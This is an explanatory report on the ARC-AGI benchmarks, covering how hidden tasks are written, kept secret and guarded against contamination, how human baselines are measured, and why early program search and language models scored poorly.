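Some people who build ARC solvers say that its tasks are less novel than they look. In the undated post *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde writes that the training set already contains every concept needed in the evaluation set, although each puzzle has its own rule. Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, and it solved 44 per cent of the public evaluation tasks. The training data included the demonstration pairs from the evaluation tasks, which ARC's rules allow. When Vakde trained the network on each task separately, the score fell to 20 per cent, so much of its success came from what the tasks have in common. Hu (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, reached 60.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 with a network that treats the grids as images and was also trained only on ARC data.

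Vakde doesn't list the concepts, so the statement is based on long familiarity with the tasks and on the scores. The statement is compatible with Ouellette's argument, though. Chollet intended the training tasks to introduce all the priors, but a new combination of old concepts can be far from every training example.

Vakde also claims that a developer with enough computing power for training can in effect bring the test set into distribution, which conflicts more directly with the idea of an open world. Vakde suspects that language models came to score well this way, by practising on large numbers of artificial ARC tasks. Vakde points out that models that had done well on ARC-AGI-1 did badly on ARC-AGI-2 when it appeared, and argues that this should not have happened if they had learned to reason in general. The drop fits that explanation, but ARC-AGI-2 tasks also need longer chains of reasoning,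 so a model with a real but limited general ability would have done worse on them too.

### What "out-of-distribution" means for ARC

In the strict statistical sense, test data are out-of-distribution whenever their distribution differs at all from that of the training data. This definition is too broad to be useful for ARC, because even a change in the usual colours would qualify.

A common alternative is to call a task new if its sequence of operations did not occur in training, but this can be misleading because a new sequence may have the same overall effect as one seen in training. Pruthi and colleagues trained networks on chains of text operations, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels, and tested them on chains absent from training. Networks trained only on final outputs scored 70 per cent when every test chain had the same overall effect as a training chain, and 4 per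 cent when none did. Pruthi and colleagues therefore propose that a combination is out-of-distribution only if its overall effect, from input to output, is new.

Even this is hard to check. The 4 per cent figure depends on counting two chains as equivalent if their outputs agree on as little as 1 per cent of inputs. Requiring agreement on 95 per cent let partial duplicates into the supposedly new group, and its score rose to 84 per cent.

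The same thing can happen by accident in ARC. Many teams enlarge their training data by rotating and mirroring existing tasks. Ouellette's 2025 paper describes a training set with a task that shifts cells to the right and none that shifts them to the left. Mirroring the input and output of the right-shift task produces a left-shift task, so a test task that was meant to be new ends up in the training data.

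The answer also depends on what counts as a single input. If the input is one grid, every ARC task changes the relation between input and answer, which is the most severe sort of shift. But a solver receives the whole task, including the demonstrations, and at that level the relation never changes, because the solver always has to find the rule that the demonstrations share and apply it to the test grid. A network trained on a wide enough variety of tasks might then interpolate between tasks even if it has never seen a similar rule, in which case the hidden tasks would be unusual inputs to a familiar problem.

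Whether a hidden task is out-of-distribution therefore depends on both the task and the data that a particular system has trained on. ARC's designers can make a task unlike every public puzzle, but they cannot control the artificial puzzles that a company generates for training, and usually cannot inspect them.

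## How are the hidden tasks made different and kept unseen?

ARC's designers write each task by hand, compare tasks to remove any that share a solution, and divide them into sets with different degrees of secrecy.

### Writing tasks by hand

In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues explain that people wrote every task, each with a different logic, to keep the collection novel and diverse. The writers for ARC-AGI-2 were staff of the ARC Prize Foundation and its partners, including members of Ndea, a company that Chollet and Knoop founded. ARC-AGI-2 also includes some tasks left over from earlier rounds.

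A program could write tasks much faster, but it would build them all from a fixed stock of parts. Nguyen and Trinh ran into this problem when they generated practice tasks by machine. Their generator proposed 89,600 rules, each with different program text, but 35,128 of them did the same thing as another rule, either exactly or after a rotation or reflection. The surviving rules fell into seven families, so a developer who knew the families could in principle write one solver for the whole collection. ARC is meant to avoid drawing its tasks from a closed set like this.

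Human writers can repeat themselves too. For ARC-AGI-2, reviewers compared the candidate tasks side by side and marked two as redundant if one program would probably solve both. Suppose two tasks both flip the grid, but one turns everything red and the other turns everything blue. A program that reads the new colour from the demonstrations solves both, so only one task could stay. A task in which coloured cells drop to the bottom edge would also stay, because it needs a different program.

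The check relies on reviewers noticing that two tasks are similar, and the 360 evaluation tasks alone form 64,620 pairs. It also compares whole solutions, so two tasks that share several steps can both stay in the set.

### The four sets

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Who can see the tasks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Everyone | Learning the format and the Core Knowledge priors |
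| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Everyone | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | The foundation, and AI companies' servers during a test | Scores of commercial models, and running scores during a competition |
| Private | 100 | 120 | A few trusted people | Final competition results |

The foundation added the semi-private set to ARC-AGI-1 in mid-2024, so that it could test commercial models without sending them the private tasks. The ARC-AGI-2 training set is a general store of practice material, which includes many easy tasks, and the foundation did not match its difficulty to that of the other sets. (The report on the 2025 competition gives its size as 400, but Nguyen and Trinh, who worked with the data, give 1,000.)

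ARC Prize gives two reasons for running its own tests on hidden tasks. Self-reported scores are hard to compare because developers choose different tasks and prompts, and a high score on public tasks may come from memory.

### Scoring without an internet connection

Competition entries run offline, so they cannot send the hidden tasks to anyone or pass them to a commercial model. In 2024 each entry had twelve hours on one P100 graphics processor. Since 2025 each has had four L4 processors, and twelve hours for 240 hidden tasks allows an average of three minutes per task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the computing budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. The foundation's own tests of commercial models can cost up to $10,000 per run.

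Every entry attempts both hidden sets in the same run. Kaggle shows the entrant the semi-private score straight away but withholds the private score, which decides the ranking, until the competition closes. ARC Prize kept this arrangement for 2026, the last year of ARC-AGI-2 on Kaggle.

Entrants can tune their programs to any score they are shown, even if they never see a task. Nguyen and Trinh reported 189 runs on the semi-private tasks. Repeated runs of the same program had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so a team that tries many versions and keeps the best will partly be choosing a lucky run. In one set of five runs, the mean score was 33.06 and the best was 34.86. NVARC, which won in 2025, reported 27.64 per cent on hidden tasks that year, but its final private score was 24.03 per cent. Chance and this kind of selection could easily produce that difference of about four tasks out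 of 120.

### The faults of ARC-AGI-1

Chollet and colleagues listed several faults of the first version of ARC-AGI in their report on the 2024 competition and expanded on them in the paper that introduced ARC-AGI-2.

The first was that many hidden tasks could be solved by brute force, with a program that tries huge numbers of combinations of operations until one fits the demonstrations. The best single entry in the 2020 competition solved 20 per cent of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49 per cent. The pooled figure overstates what any one program could do, since the teams had given their programs different operations. Most of the successful entries relied on this kind of search, so a high score could reflect computing power more than efficient reasoning.

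Another fault was that all four competitions from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and the organisers gave entrants a score on them after each submission. Chollet and colleagues estimate that this disclosed about 10,000 scores. Suppose a team adds an operation that makes coloured cells fall, and its score rises from 31 to 32. The team now knows that at least one hidden task probably involves something like falling, so it can write more operations of that sort. A single score gives very little information, but across thousands of submissions entrants could fit their programs to the peculiarities of those 100 tasks.

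Solvers also generally found the public evaluation tasks easier than the private ones. If a system scored 40 per cent on the public tasks and 30 per cent on the private ones, nobody could tell how much of the gap came from overfitting and how much from harder tasks.

Finally, the foundation had not collected its own human results for the hidden tasks under consistent conditions. Most of the tasks were also so simple that the benchmark could not distinguish between capable people.

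### How ARC-AGI-2 tried to correct them

Work on the second version began in late 2021. The designers wrote more tasks than they needed and tried them on paid volunteers. A task went forward only if at least two people independently solved one or more of its test inputs within their first two attempts.

To even out the difficulty, the designers calculated the share of volunteers who completely solved each task. They then divided the tasks so that average human accuracy on the public evaluation, semi-private and private sets differed by no more than one percentage point. New tasks went mainly to the hidden sets, and previously public tasks stayed public.

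This calibration is based on human performance, and different tasks may be hard for an AI system. A system will do better on an older public task it has trained on than on a new one, even if people find the two equally hard. Matching human accuracy therefore makes a gap between public and hidden scores easier to interpret, but does not guarantee that the two sets are equally hard for an AI system.

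To resist brute-force search, the designers combined several interacting rules in a single task, used steps that depend on earlier steps, and made rules depend on context. In one task, the colour of a shape's outline determines which side of the grid the solver stacks it on. Other tasks define their own symbols, such as a key in which the number of holes in a rectangle determines what colour to give each shape. Each of these features lengthens the program that a search has to find.

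The program that won in 2020 scored 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks and 1.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's. This drop fits the designers' aim of resisting brute force, but it is weak evidence that ARC-AGI-2 resists brute force in particular, because the other systems' scores fell too. OpenAI's o3, for example, went from 53 to 3 per cent. Chollet and colleagues also warn that scores below 5 per cent are mostly noise.

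The new tasks addressed the problem created by the 10,000 disclosed scores, and the separate semi-private set now provides the ongoing feedback that the private set used to give.

### How testing a model exposes the tasks

To test most commercial models, the foundation must send each task to the company's servers because it cannot run the models on its own machines. The request contains the demonstration pairs and the test input but not the correct output. A company that kept these requests could still have human workers or a strong model solve the tasks, then use them to train later models, though not the one being tested, whose training is already complete. The foundation calls the set semi-private because of this risk.

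Under its testing policy, ARC Prize requires every company whose models it tests to accept a zero data retention agreement, a promise to keep none of the requests. It keeps web search off because a search query could put part of a task on the web. It tests commercial models only from companies that earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that paying customers push such companies to build models that work generally. Companies may not use the tests as a development tool, and ARC Prize can remove results and bar a company that targets the hidden tasks. ARC Prize also releases a new version each year, which moves the main measurement to new tasks before the old ones have had much exposure.

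An independent panel of three academics, Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra, reviews the policy but not each result.

The foundation also compares public and semi-private scores. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so a contaminated model should do better on them than on the semi-private ones. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Poetiq, a company that builds software around other firms' language models, found that many of those models did significantly worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones. The site named contamination as the likely cause. On ARC-AGI-1, however, some of the drop would occur without contamination, because the public tasks are easier.

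For solvers that outside developers submit, the foundation accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, or 3 on ARC-AGI-2, where the sets are better matched. The ARC-AGI-2 sets have only 120 tasks each, so an uncontaminated system could easily exceed the 3-point limit by chance. If a system can solve half of all such tasks, chance alone gives the difference between its two scores a standard deviation of about 6.5 points.

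According to the policy, a gap between public and semi-private scores that narrows over time can be a sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This sign is lost as scores approach the maximum, because the gap must then be small anyway. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5 per cent on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, so its public score can be at most 2.5 points higher, whether or not anything leaked.

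### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the requirement to keep no data conflicted with Anthropic's terms for a new model, Claude Fable 5, which required Anthropic to retain the data sent to the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reported that the foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have retained the hidden tasks. The foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

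The foundation was protecting the remaining usefulness of the semi-private set. Once a company holds the tasks, nobody outside it can tell whether having them helped a later model score highly, even if the company never trains on them. Protecting the set left the foundation without a verified score for a leading model for a time.

ARC Prize had resumed testing Anthropic's models by 24 July, when it published semi-private results for Claude Opus 5, including 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder compared Opus 5 with Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3, so Fable 5 had a score on that version too. The foundation's policy still requires zero data retention from every company it tests, so the dispute appears to have ended on the foundation's terms, at least for Opus 5.

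### Overfitting without seeing the hidden tasks

A model can also become specialised in ARC without any leak, which ARC Prize called "overfitting on knowledge" in December 2025. Unlike an ordinary overfitted network, which does badly on hidden test data, such a model does well on the hidden tasks because they closely resemble public ones. The hidden set therefore does not reveal the overfitting.

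The technical paper on *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model could be prepared for the hidden tasks without seeing them. A company generates a large number of puzzles in the ARC format, has a model attempt them, and checks the answers automatically. It then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After enough rounds, the model has practised the kinds of rules that ARC's designers tend to invent.

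ARC-AGI-2's designers matched the public and hidden sets so that a score on one would predict a score on the other. This may have made overfitting easier. Chollet and colleagues write that reasoning models can overfit when the public and private tasks are too similar, for instance when both come from the same distribution. They believe this is happening, intentionally or not, with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

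The evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. The foundation's software sends grids as digits and doesn't mention ARC or colours, but the model wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's own displays use these colours for 3 and 6. Even a model that knew the ten colours, but not which digit each belonged to, would have only a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both correctly. Gemini had almost certainly learned the convention from public ARC material and recognised the format from the digits alone.

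The model's knowledge that 3 means green is a single example. It shows that ARC data were well represented in the model's training, but not that any hidden task was included. Knowing the colour code does not solve a puzzle, and Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much the familiarity helps.

Adding artificial training tasks does not always help. Nguyen and Trinh trained a small model, which writes answer grids directly, on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks, and its average semi-private score rose from 28.96 to 31.72. Adding up to 95,993 artificial tasks brought no further gain. These tasks looked quite different from the real ones. The output had the same shape as the input in only 10.2 per cent of the artificial pairs, against 69.8 per cent in the public evaluation set. NVARC, however, trained on millions of samples, many of them artificial, and won the 2025 competition. Both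 results fit the idea that practice helps most when it closely resembles the benchmark, though the two projects differed in many other ways.

### What contamination can and cannot explain

If the semi-private tasks leaked, a company's next model could recall their answers and score higher on that set, and the foundation could detect this only indirectly. Such a leak could not explain a high score on the private set, because the foundation never sends those tasks to a commercial model.

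Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams scored above 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks in the results released on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, who entered under the name Fields Model, scored highest with 91.25 per cent, compared with the previous year's winning score of 24.03 per cent. All the winning systems are open source and can run offline, so they cannot have memorised the private tasks unless someone breached the private set. Given their success, a leak is not needed to explain why commercial models score about 90 per cent on the semi-private set, although one may still have occurred.

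Even when the test tasks are kept secret, a system may benefit from practice on similar ones. An offline system still has everything its language model learned beforehand, including from any public ARC tasks and any artificial ones that its makers used. A hidden task can be a new puzzle for such a system even if the format, the usual objects and many of the steps are familiar. Chollet and colleagues still regard this as progress, because the models adapt to tasks some distance from what they know, which memorisation alone would not allow.

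For ARC-AGI-3, the designers made less of the material public. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. The new version has 25 public games and 55 in the semi-private set alone. The public games still reveal the format. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles without having any of the hidden ones.

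## How well do people solve the tasks without training?

When a machine fails a hidden task unlike any public one, the machine may generalise poorly or the task may be flawed. A flawed task's demonstrations might fit several rules equally well, or its rule might depend on an idea that only its author would think of. ARC's designers therefore use people as a control. If ordinary people who have never practised on ARC can solve a task, its few demonstrations and everyday priors must together be enough to find the rule.

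"Without training" here means without practice on ARC. Adult volunteers have decades of experience with objects, pictures and often video games, so the control measures the combined effect of their priors and a few examples, and can't separate the two.

The first evidence of how well people solve the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 came from two testers, who scored 97 and 98 per cent and between them solved every task. But Chollet and colleagues associate scores above 97 per cent with people at the higher end of the intelligence range, so these results are weak evidence of how a typical person would do.

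### Crowd workers on the public tasks

LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested 1,729 people on the 800 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Most participants received five tasks, drawn at random from either the 400 training tasks or the 400 evaluation tasks. On average, ten to twelve people tried each task. After a practice task and a quiz on the instructions, participants drew their answers in an editable grid. They had three attempts at each task and learned only whether each attempt was right.

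| Attempts allowed | Average score, training tasks | Average score, evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% |

AI systems get two attempts, so the figures to compare with theirs are 72.6 and 60.2 per cent.

Many participants left early, including 242 of the 946 people working on evaluation tasks. The three-attempt average on that set would be 55.9 per cent if they had all failed their remaining tasks, and 68.9 per cent if they had all solved them. The range for the training tasks is narrower, from 73.3 to 77.2 per cent.

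About a third of the people given evaluation tasks solved all of theirs, while a sixth solved none. Yet for 790 of the 800 tasks, at least one person found the solution within three attempts. The other ten may also be solvable, since only about ten people tried each.

LeGris and colleagues distinguish performance (how well a paid internet worker typically does) from competence (whether people can solve the task at all). Performance depends on test conditions such as pay. Participants received $10 for a session of roughly 25 minutes, plus a $1 bonus that depended on one randomly chosen task, so they had little financial reason to persist with a hard puzzle. About a tenth of the wrong answers were copies of a grid already on the screen, which looks more like giving up than misreading a rule.

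Learning that an answer was wrong helped a minority of people correct it. A second attempt raised people's average score on evaluation tasks from 47.8 to 60.2 per cent, a gain of about a quarter. A leading system of the time, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write thousands of candidate programs per task, gained only about a tenth, from 38.5 to 42 per cent. Some of the human gain probably came from correcting drawing mistakes, which a program doesn't make.

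### How people find a rule, and where they go wrong

In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 260 people up to 75 tasks each over two hours, because five tasks per person are too few to show how someone's approach changes with practice. They chose the tasks from ARC-AGI-1's public training set and called the collection CogARC. Forty people, recruited through a university job board and supervised by video call, solved 89.5 per cent of tasks on average within three attempts. The other 220, recruited online, averaged 80.1 per cent, with individual scores from 13.7 to 100 per cent. The online average excludes 13 people who solved ten tasks or fewer, which raises it slightly.

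People needed more attempts on tasks with more complex rules. Three raters had judged each rule's complexity by the number of Core Knowledge ideas in it and how those ideas interacted. Grid size, the number of colours and the number of cells to change made no measurable difference to difficulty. People also studied the examples of harder tasks for longer before making their first mark. Once they started drawing, how directly they worked was unrelated to whether they were right.

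The online participants began drawing sooner as the session went on, but they needed slightly more attempts per task. Fatigue could have hidden a small benefit from practice, but there was no sign that solving dozens of ARC tasks makes a person better at solving the next one. The human scores therefore seem to reflect abilities that people had before the test.

People often made the same mistakes. In one task, which required completing a rotating pattern, 54 people gave the correct answer on their first attempt, while 71 gave one of three popular wrong answers. Ahn and colleagues attribute these shared mistakes to shared inductive biases, which are tendencies to favour some rules over others that also seem to fit the examples. Those biases let people learn from three examples, but they can also lead many people to the same wrong rule. A task's official answer is the one its author had in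 mind, so people do well on ARC partly because they usually share the author's biases. A machine with different biases could find a reasonable rule and still get no credit.

### Selecting tasks that people can solve

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation ran its own tests and used the results to decide which tasks to keep. Between November 2024 and May 2025, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in 515 sessions of 90 minutes, most of them in San Diego. Participants worked alone at computers in a conference room and received $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each task they solved. They succeeded in 62 per cent of their attempts at individual test inputs, and the median attempt took 2.3 minutes. Their scores showed no clear relationship to their occupation, mathematical background or experience with puzzles.

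These figures cover all the candidate tasks, including those the foundation later rejected. Chollet and colleagues report 1,417 candidates, each tried by nine or ten people on average.

At least two people had to solve each task, at least in part. This rule removes tasks that nobody can solve, but it lets through some that few people can. If one person in ten can solve a task and ten people try it, the chance that two or more succeed is 1 − 0.9^10 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9, or about 26 per cent. If one person in five can solve it, the chance is 62 per cent. A large pool of candidate tasks can therefore yield a fair number of hard ones that passed partly by luck. As a further check, two independent testers completed every task in the three evaluation sets.

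After selection, people solved 66 per cent of the test inputs they attempted, and the average success rate per task was 75 per cent. Both figures probably include the easier public training tasks. The 60 per cent average that ARC Prize published when it launched ARC-AGI-2 is the most suitable human figure to compare with AI scores on the semi-private set.

### Testing people on the games

The foundation tested the games of ARC-AGI-3 on people several times a week during development. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games in a San Francisco testing centre. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person played a game only once, without instructions, for at most 30 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. Developers revised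 the games that failed, using video replays to find where players got stuck.

The foundation excluded people who raced through games with little effort and counted a session as an attempt only if the player made more than 30 actions. Both choices probably raise the measured success rate.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent) at the 25 public games. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. Many people who failed had come close. For example, four of the twelve who didn't finish bp35 had completed eight of its nine levels. The hidden games are harder by design, so the finishing rate on those is probably lower.

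Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the games. In a quarter of the 144 recorded runs, players compared something in the game to something they knew from elsewhere, even though the designers had kept familiar symbols out of the games. One player took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when the game behaved differently.

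Players often explored without a theory, simply to see what would happen. Liu and colleagues counted 1,002 failed attempts to reach a goal or intermediate step, and the players recovered from 916 of them. This recovery rate is higher than it would be for people in general, because the researchers analysed only games that players had finished.

### The human action baseline

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends both on finishing the game and on how the number of actions a system takes on each level compares with a human baseline. At first, the baseline was the second-lowest number of actions anyone had needed. ARC Prize later changed it to the median among people who completed the level, because one lucky early choice by a fast player could set a baseline that even good players would not match.

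If ten people try a level and four complete it, in 20, 24, 30 and 50 actions, the old baseline would be 24. The new one would be 30, because the foundation takes the higher of the two middle values when the number of finishers is even. The score is the square of the ratio of human to machine actions, so an AI system that needs 30 actions would get 64 per cent for the level under the old baseline and 100 per cent under the new one.

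Neither baseline includes the six people who gave up, so each represents a typical successful player rather than a typical player. A machine that gives up, by contrast, gets zero for the level.

### What "humans score 100 per cent" means

Chollet and colleagues state that humans can solve 100 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, and the foundation makes the same claim for ARC-AGI-3. This means that each task was solved by at least two people, not that anyone solved all of them or that the average person would come close. If ten people attempted the same five tasks and a different pair solved each one, every task would count as solvable by humans, but the average score would be 20 per cent.

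The figure is also partly guaranteed, because the foundation removed the tasks that fewer than two people had solved. It still shows that people can solve the remaining tasks, which is what a control needs to establish. But it is a poor standard for judging a single AI system, because it pools the successes of hundreds of people. Pooling helps machines too, as the combined entries of the 2020 competition showed.

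ARC Prize published both kinds of figure for human performance when it launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The table compares them with OpenAI's o3-preview, which was then the strongest system on ARC-AGI-1.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel (at least two people) | 98% | 100% |
| Human panel (average) | 64.2% | 60% |
| o3-preview, low-compute setting | 75.7% | about 4% |

On ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview scored 22 points below the panel but 15 points above the H-ARC average of 60.2 per cent for people given two attempts, the same number the model had. With three attempts, people averaged 64.2 per cent, 11 points below the model. Neither comparison is exact, because the people worked on the public evaluation tasks and the model on the semi-private ones. On ARC-AGI-2, the model scored far below both the panel and the average person.

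By July 2026 the choice of baseline also mattered for ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent on the semi-private tasks, 30 points above the human average but almost 10 points short of 100 per cent.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation said at launch that people could solve 100 per cent of the games while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, whereas the AI figure is a score for efficient play. A person who finished every level with twice the baseline number of actions would score only 25 per cent on the AI measure. The forum commenter momom2 called the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measures to produce the result it wanted.

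The accusation goes too far, since the foundation published its selection rule and the step-by-step records of people playing the public games. The comparison did exaggerate the gap, but the gap would have been large on any reasonable measure. People finished 42 per cent of their attempts at the public games, while the best model at launch scored 0.5 per cent on the semi-private ones.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that, in one of the foundation's set-ups, the model needed fewer actions than the same human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level, so this figure understates the model's lead over an average first-time player.

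## Why did trained networks and program search stall at first?

Between 2020 and early 2024, no machine came close to human performance on ARC. The best score on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 rose from about 21 per cent to about 34 per cent, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* describes the benchmark's first five years as incremental progress before a sudden jump. Chollet and colleagues point out that developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000 over roughly the same period. The best ARC scores barely improved as a result.

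Researchers had two main tools, program search and trained networks. A network could predict either the answer or the program that produces it.

### The 2020 competition

The first public competition ran for three months on Kaggle in 2020. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it drew 913 teams and offered $20,000 in prizes. Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed under the name Icecuber, won with a program that used no machine learning. It scored 20.6 per cent on the private tasks.

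Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, describe the top two entries. Wind's program combined 142 hand-made grid operations. The runner-up scored 19 per cent using 50 operations and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the more promising candidates and alters them at random. Together the two programs solved about 31 per cent of the private tasks, which was still the best result in April 2023.

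If the combination kept every task that either program could solve, the two had only about nine solved tasks in common. So two programs of the same general type, with nearly equal scores, solved mostly different puzzles, probably because they used different operations.

Wind doubted that the winning solution "brings us closer to AGI", and a member of the second team wrote that nobody in the competition had found a satisfying solution based on AI. Even so, brute-force search over hand-written operations remained the dominant approach for three more years, including in the two competitions that Lab42 ran in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes.

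### How program search works

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee describe Wind's program, which starts from 42 functions, such as cropping a grid, filling the inside of an object or recolouring. Some functions come in several versions, such as one for each colour to erase, which brings the total to 142. Every function takes one grid and returns one grid.

The program then applies each of the 142 functions to all the task's input grids at once, including the test input, and stores the results. It applies the functions again to those results, up to four layers deep. It merges chains of functions that produce the same grids, and ends up with as many as ten million stored candidates.

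The program then looks for a chain that turned every demonstration input into the correct output. Any such chain is a candidate solution, which the program has already applied to the test input. If no chain fits exactly, a fallback routine stacks several stored grids like transparent sheets to match the demonstration outputs as closely as possible. Finally, the program ranks its solutions by simplicity and submits the top three, the number that the rules then allowed.

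Long chains are hard to search because each extra step multiplies the number of possible chains by 142. A computer testing a million chains a second would need seven minutes for all the four-step chains, 16 hours for the five-step chains and three months for the six-step chains. Programmers call this growth the combinatorial explosion, and merging duplicates only delays it.

Wind limited the combinatorial explosion by allowing only functions of a single grid. A function that merges two grids could take any pair of the ten million stored candidates, which makes 10^14 possible pairs in one extra step. This restriction meant the search could not express rules such as "combine the left half with the right half". The fallback routine, which combines grids only after the enumeration has finished, recovered some of them.

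### Three ways for a search to fail

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee distinguish three causes of failure. The search's operations may be unable to express the rule, the search may run out of time before reaching a rule it could express, or it may find a program that fits every demonstration but gives the wrong answer on the test input.

Fixing one of these problems tends to make the others worse. A search through all possible Python programs would have every operation it needed, but it would almost never reach the right program by chance, and many of the programs it did find would just store the demonstration outputs and print them. A small set of specialised operations keeps the search short, but its designer has to guess in advance what the hidden tasks will require.

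Wind's own scores show how much depended on the guess. The program solved 160 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, or 40 per cent, but only about half that share of the private ones. Wind had designed the operations after solving 100 of the public evaluation tasks by hand. Much of the generalising on the public set was therefore Wind's own, and the private set gave less credit for it. (Some of the gap has another cause, since the private tasks were generally harder.)

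### Language models that answered directly

A language model encodes far more prior knowledge than a set of 142 grid operations, and by 2023 several groups had tried prompting one for the answer grid directly. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee wrote each task as rows of digits and had the models complete the final grid. They gave each model three guesses, one on the original task, one with rows and columns swapped, and one with the grids rotated by 90 degrees.

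| Solver | Public training tasks solved (of 400) | Public evaluation tasks solved (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 13 | 1 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 15 | 3 |
| LLaMA, 33 billion weights | 24 | 9 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion weights | 37 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 13 |
| GPT-4 | 85 | 32 |
| Wind's program search | 209 | 160 |

Larger models did better, but GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, solved 8 per cent of the evaluation tasks. A program that used no learning solved five times as many.

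Language models struggled partly because they read a grid as one long line of text. In a grid ten cells wide, two cells that touch vertically are eleven tokens apart, so a vertical line is much harder to pick out than a horizontal one. Swapping rows and columns makes vertical lines horizontal. With two extra versions of each task, GPT-4 solved 32 evaluation tasks instead of 15, although some of that gain must come from having three guesses instead of one.

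A model that answers directly, cell by cell, also never tests its rule on the demonstrations, whereas program search discards a rule as soon as one demonstration contradicts it. An early mistake stays in the text from which the model predicts the remaining cells.

Language models did poorly even on easier tasks. Galanti and Baron (2024), in *Intelligence Analysis of Language Models*, tested four openly available models on 50 ARC tasks that an earlier search program had solved, and none of the models solved more than two. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, with one worked example in the prompt, made no consistent difference. They also cite earlier results in which GPT-4 solved five of the same 50 tasks without such reasoning and nine with it. Because the tasks were chosen from those a search program had solved, the comparison favours search.

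Some of the correct answers were correct by accident. In one task, the shape had to move down by one row. The model Mixtral produced an explanation that every row should shift right by one cell, but its output grid correctly showed the shape moved down.

Moskvichev and colleagues wrote 160 new tasks around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "extend to the boundary", and made them deliberately easier than Chollet's. People scored above 80 per cent on every concept. Wind's program averaged 51 per cent across the concepts, and GPT-4 averaged 19 per cent. GPT-4 always replied with a properly formed grid, so its low score came from wrong answers.

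However, the networks and the search programs solved mostly different tasks. GPT-4 solved 85 of the public training tasks and a search system called DreamCoder solved 70, but they had only 26 in common. This suggested combining the two approaches, and the natural way was to let a network choose which programs the search should try first.

### Letting a network order the search

Researchers had already used DreamCoder, a program-writing system, on problems such as sorting lists and drawing figures. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted it to ARC with a language of 77 operations. A small network estimates which operations a task's solution is likely to contain, and the search tries the likely programs first.

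Such a network needs training tasks with known solutions, which ARC doesn't provide. DreamCoder makes its own by generating random programs and running them on ARC grids. The first tasks it made were too convoluted for even a person to solve, so the researchers limited the programs to a depth of three operations.

With the network, the search tried about a tenth as many programs before finding a solution and solved nearly twice as many tasks in a fixed time. But if each step offers 77 choices, a tenfold saving lets the search reach programs only about half a step longer. After trying 3.1 billion programs, the system had solved 70 training tasks and 18 evaluation tasks, far fewer than Wind.

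Ouellette's GridCoder (2024) relies more on its network, which has 452 million weights and was trained on artificial tasks and the programs that solve them. Given one demonstration pair, the network outputs a program as a sequence of tokens, each of which is an operation or a marker. One marker starts a new level, whose operations work on the results of the previous level.

One of Ouellette's example programs has three levels. The first takes the left half and the right half of the grid. The second merges the halves with OR, which means that a cell is filled if it is filled in either half. The third changes every filled cell to colour 3. On a small invented grid, the program works like this:

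```
input           left half   right half   merged with OR   recoloured
5 0 0 0 0 7     5 0 0       0 0 7        5 0 7            3 0 3
0 5 0 0 7 0     0 5 0       0 7 0        0 5 0            0 3 0
```

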